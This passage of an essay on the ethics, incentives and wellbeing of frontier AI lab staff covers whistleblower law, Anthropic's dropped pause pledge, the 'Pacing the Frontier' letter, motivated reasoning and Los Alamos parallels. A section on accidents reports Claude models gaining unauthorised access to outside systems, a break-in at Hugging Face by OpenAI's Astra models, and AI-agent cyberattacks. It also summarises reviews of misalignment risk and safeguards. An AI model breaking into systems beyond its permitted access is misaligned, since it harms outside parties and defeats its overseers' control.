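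The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't, and neither would an outside contractor. Older Californian law protects other employees who report suspected illegal acts, including breaches of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But this helps only if the framework sets binding rules. In the exchange with Amodei that Mowshowitz summarises, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws has none on how it uses models internally.

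European Union law protects more people but covers fewer kinds of concern. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. They can also go public if their report doesn't lead to timely action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If an employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason. But the directive only protects people who report breaches of EU law, and most of the staff at American labs work under American law.

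The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close several of these gaps. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, and protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure broke no law. Employers could not make people sign these rights away. Someone fired for making a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

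These laws make it safer for an employee to report concerns about a project to someone who might stop it, but they don't let her stop it herself. This protection matters much less if regulators have no power to intervene or no expertise to judge what she tells them.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A company can also strengthen its employees' position by making commitments that bind it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A junior tester who thought a model was too dangerous could then point to a written rule instead of making threats. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it described the original policy as "an internal forcing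 function" and said the policy had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons.

That third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the danger levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

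Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive's remark in TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In place of the old promise, the company now sets public but non-binding safety goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a risk report every three to six months.

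A promise to pause is most useful when the evidence is unclear and a rival is close behind, but Anthropic cited those conditions when it dropped its own. The company was unusually open about its reasons, and a promise it couldn't keep would not have protected anyone. But employees who want a pause now have to win an argument about risk and competition each time. They may also find it hard to rely on the remaining thresholds, since Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

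### Pacing the Frontier

By July, the people asking for a way to slow down included the labs' leaders. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it became public on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later had 1,171. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Jan Leike, now an Anthropic employee, also signed.

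The signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to slow down, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They also didn't say what they would do if the government refused, so the letter contained no threat to quit. A chief executive could sign it without giving anything up, which may help explain why the companies responded so warmly. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman saying the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment.

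John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment beside his signature that the labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Staff could have used their bargaining power here, because an employer can act on such a request by itself.

The government gave them little of what they had asked for. On 29 September President Trump published voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry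 accord*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An international effort to pace AI would be very difficult without China.

The letter may still have been useful. Researchers at rival labs now know that over a thousand of their peers want the option of slowing down, and their employers know it too. Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown, but he cited the recent cyberattacks by AI agents as a reason, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

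### Accidents, resignations and outside reviewers

Accidents can change a lab's behaviour faster than petitions do. OpenAI restricted its Astra models the month after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Safety staff were presumably involved in these responses, but a company whose models have just broken into another business has legal and commercial reasons to act, whatever its employees think.

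Resignations had less visible effects that autumn. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were already under way. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he had been responsible for telling the public how safe the models were, but by leaving he gave up the chance to shape the next report.

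An outside review provides some evidence about what safety staff achieve when they stay. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

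If they are right, safety work inside Anthropic is not yet the main thing protecting the public. It doesn't follow that the work is useless, because the protection that comes from weak models won't last. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of wanting to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance of being able to if nothing stops it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is:

5% × 1% × 50% = 0.025%

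If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to, and nothing else changes, the risk rises 50-fold to 1.25%. The safeguards would have to fail only 1% of the time to bring it back to 0.025%. (All these numbers are invented.) A safety researcher can therefore justify staying by the safeguards she expects to have ready for later models, but she can't take much credit for the low risk today. If she doubts that the safeguards will improve fast enough, the same calculation gives her reason to press for a slower pace.

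Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and some of its staff have close social ties to people at the labs. That criticism is fair if METR is compared with a bank regulator, but outside review has already had some effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search missed one of the four break-ins, and that staff came across the missing records while gathering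 material to share with METR.

### Which demands succeed

Staff have most often succeeded when they asked for something specific that would hurt the company much less than losing them. Google could give up one small contract, and OpenAI could add wording to another. The demand to restore Altman was much bigger, but investors wanted it too and nearly the whole company was ready to leave. Requests for protection when speaking out have also done fairly well, and they have lasted better than Google's weapons pledge because California put some of them into law, where a company's new management can't remove them.

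Employees have been much less successful at getting a company to keep giving up something valuable. The Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause when keeping it would have put the company at a disadvantage to competitors. No frontier lab has stopped developing more capable models because its staff asked it to.

But they have not really tried the strongest version of that demand. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* outnumber the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023, and if each departure cost $5 million, losing them all would cost the industry nearly $6 billion. But they are spread across rival companies, and a researcher who walks out alone mostly helps her employer's competitors. The proposed work stoppage is meant to solve that problem by having people commit to stepping away only if enough others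 do. Unlike signing a letter to the government, it would require them to risk their pay and their place in the most exciting work of their careers.

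## Do moral motives survive pay, status and absorbing work?

A person can take a job for moral reasons, stay for other ones and never notice the change. Five years after joining a frontier lab to make AI safe, a researcher may mostly enjoy the research, be fond of her colleagues and own a fortune in shares. If a friend asks why she stays, she may give her original reason and believe it.

Yoshua Bengio accuses himself of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. In his open letter, he described "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He told himself that the catastrophic risks of AI, if real, were remote, and that other people would find fixes in time. He could no longer believe this once ChatGPT came out. Part of his mistake was more innocent, since he also says the field was much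 further along than he and many others had assumed. Even he may not be able to tell how much wishful thinking, rather than bad forecasting, shaped his old view.

Mrinank Sharma noticed something similar while he was still at a lab. He led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026. News reports focused on his line that "the world is in peril". *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his whole letter, which is less about AI than the headlines suggested. Sharma was worried about "a whole series of interconnected crises", and he hoped to take a degree in poetry. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society, and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example, so it is unclear which pressures he meant. He also praised his colleagues' integrity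 and their willingness to make difficult decisions.

Both men noticed the problem in themselves. People who never notice it will sincerely report that their motives are fine, so personal testimony can't show how common it is. Experiments can provide a little better evidence, because psychologists and economists can randomly give people a stake in an outcome and see how it affects their judgement.

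### Two sides of the same case

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the best-known experiments, in which pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case about a motorcycle accident. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award. They then had half an hour to settle, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree.

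In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when people learned which side they were on. When pairs knew their sides before reading the file, the motorcyclist's guess was on average about $18,500 higher than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When pairs read the file and made their guesses before learning their sides, the gap was about $7,000, small enough to be due to chance, and only 6% failed to settle. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so people in the first group lost money by fooling themselves. The experimenters had expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

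Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, later tested a remedy. They gave the accident case to 98 business students, who all knew their side from the start, and had half of the pairs list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. In those pairs, the two sides' guesses at the award were $4,676 apart on average, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. People who made the list still disagreed, but the motorcyclist was about as likely as the driver to expect the lower award.

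Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who were told about the bias expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Lab staff who know a great deal about cognitive biases, as many people in the AI safety community do, may therefore not be protected by that knowledge.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Learning early which side they were on again made people less likely to settle, but the reduction was much smaller than in 1995, and the Bayesian analysis leaned towards no effect. The study found that any effect came from how people weighed the legal arguments. That fits the conclusion of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997)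 that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, tested a situation closer to that of a paid expert. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client who knew less than they did, and earned a bonus for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the bonus before comparing the investments, and others only afterwards, just before giving their advice. All of them had the same information and incentive by then, but those who learned about the bonus first more often recommended the investment that earned it. An adviser who learns about the bonus first can persuade herself that the advice is good, whereas one who has already decided that the other investment is better has to give bad advice knowingly to earn the bonus.

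A researcher who works through the arguments about AI risk before any lab has offered her a job is like the advisers who judged first, while one who does so in her second year at a lab, expecting shares, is like the other advisers. The second researcher could also easily persuade herself that her work does good. In the earlier model of one hire, whether the hire did good or harm depended on a difference of a single day in how much she sped up AI progress, and a bias far too small for her to notice could shift her estimate by that much.

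Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic includes a long list of objections to doing so, which makes it much like the exercise that helped the business students. He still took the job, so the exercise doesn't necessarily change a person's decision. It may also work less well for someone who has believed in her lab for five years than for students who had played the role of a motorcyclist for an hour.

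### "It is happening anyway"

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards do things that those standards forbid. He called the process moral disengagement. In his account, people seldom abandon their standards. They describe the act, or their own part in it, in a way that makes the standards seem not to apply. Several of his mechanisms have obvious counterparts in AI work, although the sayings below are only illustrations:

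| Mechanism | How it might sound at a lab | When it would also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing to a worthy purpose | "We're going to cure cancer." | Cures come soon enough to justify the added risk |
| Comparing oneself with someone worse | "You should see the other labs." | The lab is safer, and a worse one would otherwise lead |
| Passing responsibility upwards | "It's for governments to stop us." | Governments can act, and the lab isn't lobbying against it |
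| Spreading responsibility around | "I only clean the data." | The job hardly affects how fast AI advances |
| Playing down the harm | "Someone will solve alignment by then." | Somebody has a plan that is working |

The argument that "it is happening anyway" serves several of these purposes at once, and it predates OpenAI. In a May 2015 email that became public years later through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway" it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Eleven years after that email, Jacob Coxon described to Time an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among his colleagues. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon said people had accepted that the race was happening and focused on trying to make their own work as safe as possible,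 even if they thought there was a decent chance of it all spiralling out of control.

Bandura had some evidence from a survey of prison staff, conducted with Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo in three Southern US states that carry out executions (*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, 2005). The executioners were the most willing to justify the death penalty and deny personal responsibility. The staff who comforted the prisoners and the families mostly rejected such reasoning. This could mean that people closest to the harm have the greatest need to excuse it, or that people who already approved of executions volunteered to carry them out. If the first explanation also applies to AI, the excuses should be most common among people who train the models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

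Bandura's list is easy to misuse, because a person can say any of these things for a bad reason and still be right. If a researcher says "it's happening anyway" and critics diagnose moral disengagement, they haven't shown that the race would stop without her. A better test is whether she would accept the same excuse from someone at a lab she distrusts. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who would dismiss it from a Meta engineer should probably dismiss it when she uses it herself.

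She can also ask what would make the excuse false, and whether she would notice. If a serious agreement to slow down became possible, the race would no longer be inevitable, but a researcher who had spent years saying it was inevitable might be among the last to realize this.

### The money in 2026

These temptations were abstract when the labs were small. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. OpenAI was still private and had cut its valuation target to $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported.

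At its IPO price, Anthropic's staff had options and stock awards worth $232.5 billion. That is about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones and some of the awards belong to people who have left. The options are nearly all profit, since staff pay an average of $2.91 for a share. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. If that is roughly right, the typical employee has something like $10 million, which is several times what most Americans earn in a lifetime.

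People at other labs have also made a lot of money. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, valuing the company at $500 billion. In the summer of 2025, when Altman was contrasting missionaries with mercenaries, he said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few very senior people had received such offers.

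Money isn't all that keeps people in their jobs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta was the most famous for its pay offers but had the lowest retention rate of the four. Anthropic's lead could reflect belief in its mission, but its staff also had good reason to expect their shares to rise sharply, as they later did. The retention figures don't show how much each motive mattered, and the employees themselves may not know.

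Researchers can have a lot of money at stake and still acknowledge the danger. The Anthropic employees who made the statements of September 2026 presumably held shares, yet they put the danger very high. The race argument explains how researchers can believe this and keep working at the lab, since it gives a frightened researcher as much reason to stay as a calm one. To accept the argument, she has to believe that her own lab is much safer than its rivals and that an agreement to slow down would probably fail. Motivated reasoning is much more likely to show up in these two beliefs than in her estimate of the chance of extinction.

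### Giving it away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells a story from Jared Kaplan about a car journey he took with Dario Amodei, a fellow founder, when both were doctoral students. They spent it discussing how to find the charities that help most. Kaplan later joked about how much "largesse" the two students had to hand out.

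But the founders haven't given most of it yet and don't have to. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. They would also remain extremely rich, since their combined stake was worth about $140 billion at the offering price and the fifth they plan to keep comes to about $4 billion each. Through a special share, the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder has a say in how to cast those votes while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the flotation. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still help run the company, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

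If the founders keep their promise, it will be strong evidence that money was not their main motive. It will reveal little about whether they wanted power or a place in history, the temptations that worried Yudkowsky and Altman.

About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a scheme to donate shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion more from the company. This is generous, but it also gives unselfish employees a conflict of interest. Suppose an early employee has pledged $1 million of shares, so that charities will receive $4 million, and a good charity can save a life for $5,000. At today's share price, the donation would save 800 people. If the company halted its most advanced work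 and the shares lost half their value, the donation would save 400. She gains no money either way, but she has a strong moral reason to hope that Anthropic keeps growing, and so a motive to believe that it should.

The company's own charitable fund also stands to gain when the company's value rises, since the board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% increase. Even an employee who gives away everything she owns may not be a neutral judge of whether her lab should stop.

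### Walking away from it

Resigning is a better test in this respect, because it can cost money at once and doesn't depend on the company's success. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that this would cost him shares making up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept them, but he hadn't known that when he refused. Sharma left Anthropic nine months before the flotation and Coxon ten weeks before it. Neither has said what he gave up, though employees who leave normally lose any shares they have not yet earned. (That makes leaving expensive even for people who could easily find other work.)

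Coxon's dramatic resignation brought him fame, which a cynic might say was his motive, but he could hardly have counted on it. Jan Leike's very similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's reached about a million in its first two days (Fortune, 2026).

Costly acts like these show that some people's convictions survived the money. They don't show that those people were right about AI, and they provide little evidence about colleagues who stayed. Someone who stays because she thinks she can do more good inside has no comparable way to prove her motive, because her sacrifice looks like ordinary career success to outsiders.

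### Is talk of extinction marketing?

A harsher theory is that the fear is insincere, and that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, excites investors, and invites regulation that smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply with. The theory has appealed to critics on the left and, more recently, to some Republican politicians.

If talk of extinction were a sales tactic, the companies with the most to sell should talk about it the most. Mostly they have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, told an interviewer that AI was no more mysterious to him than a microwave oven. All three companies made enormous sums from AI without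 warning of extinction. A defender of the theory could reply that they had other things to sell, whereas a young lab has to sell the idea that AGI is coming.

The timing doesn't fit the theory well either. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when he had a hugely popular product, he was saying he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. So he talked about extinction less as he had more to market. The best evidence for the theory comes from the early period, when fear of what Google might build helped persuade Musk to fund OpenAI. But Altman's email to Musk was private, and it reads as if he believed what he was saying and also wanted to run the project.

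Anthropic's flotation was a more recent test of whether talk of extinction sells shares. Two months before the sale, Evan Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone. If such warnings attracted investors, the company should have welcomed his statement. Instead it talked about its safeguards, and Amodei, by Nate Soares's account, changed the subject on television. The shares sold above the advertised price range, so the warnings did the company no obvious harm, though they probably didn't help much either.

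A weaker version of the theory, close to Remmelt Ellen's complaint about safety-washing, is more plausible. It holds that the worry can be both real and useful to the company. That should concern critics more than a simple lie would, because sincere people don't have to work at staying consistent and are harder to argue with.

### Los Alamos after Germany

The scientists who built the atomic bomb left the fullest record of what happens to moral reasons during absorbing work. Many had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Almost everyone stayed even after it was clear, by the end of 1944, that Germany would not.

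Joseph Rotblat was the exception. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published forty years later, he says his doubts began at a dinner in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because he learned that Alsos, an American intelligence mission, had found no large German bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was going, so they were told that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

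From conversations before and long afterwards, Rotblat recorded why others had not done the same:

- The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and felt that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
- Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until peacetime.
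- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

Rotblat thought these scientists with a social conscience were a minority. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

His account needs some caution. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers contradict parts of it. His biographer Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" he later wrote, "but no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, saw clear advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where the laboratory badly needed him to run its particle accelerator. This doesn't mean that Rotblat lied, but people who leave can also make their motives sound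 purer than they were, especially after being admired for them for forty years.

Robert Wilson, who led the group Rotblat worked in, stayed and later couldn't explain why. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he would like to think that he had stopped to take stock and walked away when Germany surrendered. Everything he believed in was a reason to leave, but the idea, he said, "simply was not in the air". Everyone was so busy that the question never came up, and he doesn't describe weighing the new facts and deciding to carry on.

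J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told a government hearing in 1954 that when you see something that is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was explaining why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. Two years later, physicists found an elegant design that would work, and his opposition faded. The new design gave him a good technical reason to reconsider, but it didn't address his moral objection.

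### Those who objected in Chicago

The organised protests came from a different laboratory, in Chicago. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race in which the United States couldn't stay ahead for long. A few days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

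In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, drew up a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and even then to consider his moral responsibility. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed it. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. The army held on to it until it no longer mattered, and Truman probably never saw it.

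Chicago had finished most of its part in the project by then, while Los Alamos was working frantically towards the first test. The Chicago scientists may have objected because they finally had time to think. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two laboratories also had different leaders and different people. Unlike his colleagues, Franck had asked when he joined in 1942 for a promise that he could put his views on the bomb's use to the highest levels of government if America built it first. He settled what he would do before he was absorbed in the work, much like Gneezy's advisers who judged the investments before they heard about the bonus.

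### How weapons designers came to feel at ease

Rotblat's colleagues had a few months to get used to the idea of building a bomb without a German rival. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied people who had spent whole careers working on nuclear weapons. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he spent years among the weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. He had been active in the movement against nuclear weapons and expected to find them either callous or in denial.

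He found neither. Many of the scientists were churchgoers, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Most had come for the interesting physics and the relaxed atmosphere without thinking very hard about the ethics, and they developed their views once they were there. They believed that designing nuclear weapons saved lives because the weapons prevented wars. A few thought it more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies actually use. Secrecy kept them from discussing the ethics with their families, so if they discussed it at all, it was with people who held the same clearances. A first nuclear test was a kind of initiation, in which a designer learned that she could control something terrifying.

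Gusterson didn't conclude that the weapons scientists he studied were wrong. Nuclear deterrence may well have prevented a third world war, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without it. His work is troubling because their beliefs would probably have developed in the same way if deterrence had been about to fail. A new employee at a frontier lab who gradually comes to trust her colleagues to handle the danger may be learning something true about them or may just be settling in, and both would feel the same to her.

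### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

AI researchers' behaviour is in some ways easier to excuse than that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and in other ways harder. AI researchers mostly hope to build something useful, while the physicists were building a weapon for a government at war. But the physicists worked under military secrecy, and Rotblat couldn't even tell his friends why he was leaving. AI researchers can read their critics, sign open letters and resign publicly to an audience of 110 million people, so they have less excuse for not thinking about the ethics of their work.

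But the physicists at Los Alamos earned ordinary salaries, and none had $10 million in shares. Curiosity, comradeship and a deadline were enough to keep nearly all of them there. If anything, then, reconsidering is harder for AI researchers than it was for the physicists. But some AI researchers think their work might kill them and their own children, which should give them a stronger reason to reconsider than a bomb meant for a foreign city gave the physicists. Many of them stay anyway, perhaps because their reasons are very good or because the pay, status and work have a very strong pull.

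The race is different too. The physicists hurried mainly because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and the Alsos mission could check Germany's progress. AI labs have real competitors who publish results every few weeks. A researcher who joined because of the race won't learn one day, as Rotblat did, that it is over. She would have to decide for herself, preferably in advance, what would be a good enough reason to stop. Franck did this in 1942, before he knew how interesting the work would be.

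## What the work costs people in career and mental health

A researcher who has decided in advance what would make her stop still has to do the job until then, and she may lose a lot by stopping. Nobody seems to have published representative data on how frontier-lab staff feel, how long they work or what keeps them from leaving. The evidence comes from journalists' interviews, surveys of similar groups, and people who quit, who are probably unhappier than those who stayed.

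### Long hours and short timelines

*AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described a core group of researchers and executives who faced "a relentless grind". One of them, Josh Batson of Anthropic, had given up social media and got a similar thrill only from reading about his colleagues' experiments, which he did on the company's messaging system. "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years," he said, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Some researchers compared their situation to being at war. Several who had become multimillionaires said they had no time to enjoy the money.

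A 100-hour week with seven hours' sleep a night leaves less than three hours a day for meals, travel and family. Probably few people keep this up for long, and the article was about the most driven staff. Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI startups. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40.

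Fear adds to the pressure from competition. Jacob Coxon told The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Revkin reprints, that many of his colleagues had begun calling the run-up to self-improving AI "crunchtime" and "endgame". People who believe the next two years will settle humanity's future can feel irresponsible taking a weekend off.

But working to exhaustion can reduce the total amount of work someone does, even over a short period. Someone who works 80 hours a week for nine months, collapses and needs six months to recover has worked about 3,120 hours. Someone who works 50 hours a week for the same fifteen months has worked about 3,250. This also assumes that the eightieth hour of the week is as useful as the first. The economist John Pencavel (2014) studied British munitions workers in the First World War and found that they produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Research is very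 different from munitions work, but tiredness probably doesn't improve people's judgement about dangerous models.

Expecting advanced AI soon can also make people postpone looking after themselves. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes trying to break into AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, and repeatedly mistaking signs of illness for a lack of discipline. The author put off writing this warning for about six months, partly because so little time seemed to be left.

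Some well-known people in AI have stepped back for their health. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab and formerly of OpenAI, gave up her post in July 2026 because of prolonged stress and health problems. She told colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace a startup demands, and said she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, groups her with OpenAI's Fidji Simo and xAI's Greg Yang, who also moved to advisory roles. But Simo has a chronic heart-rate disorder and Yang has Lyme disease, so their cases are weak evidence that AI work makes people ill.

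### How common is the strain?

The most relevant recent survey covers people who mostly work outside the labs. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, described it to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. His team questioned 80 people who worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. The typical respondent reported six psychological difficulties. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Just over half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

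Few of them seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most could still do their jobs but struggled to rest. The sample is small, and people with difficulties may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages could easily be too high for the field as a whole.

It is also unclear how much of this distress comes from working on catastrophe. In Nature's 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety have the same short contracts, repeated applications and uncertain prospects as young academics. Some may blame their distress on fear for humanity, which is a more flattering explanation, when the real cause is job insecurity. A longer contract would help with job insecurity but not with fear of catastrophe.

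*Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports on a large 2022 survey of the effective altruism movement, from which many AI safety researchers come. Most respondents said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. This result probably makes the movement look healthier than it is, because people it harmed may have left before the survey. But a sense of purpose and a group of like-minded friends are good for most people, so it would be surprising if idealistic work did only harm.

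The strain is also common among people who aren't trying to save the world. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed workers across the technology industry and found that about half felt AI had made them more capable, while the other half felt shaken by it. 虎嗅网's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey, reports that it covered about 6,000 people and that the share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% to 54.7% in a year. Designers and researchers were the most anxious, but "researchers" in such surveys usually means people who study customers, not people who train models.

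### Fatalism and dread

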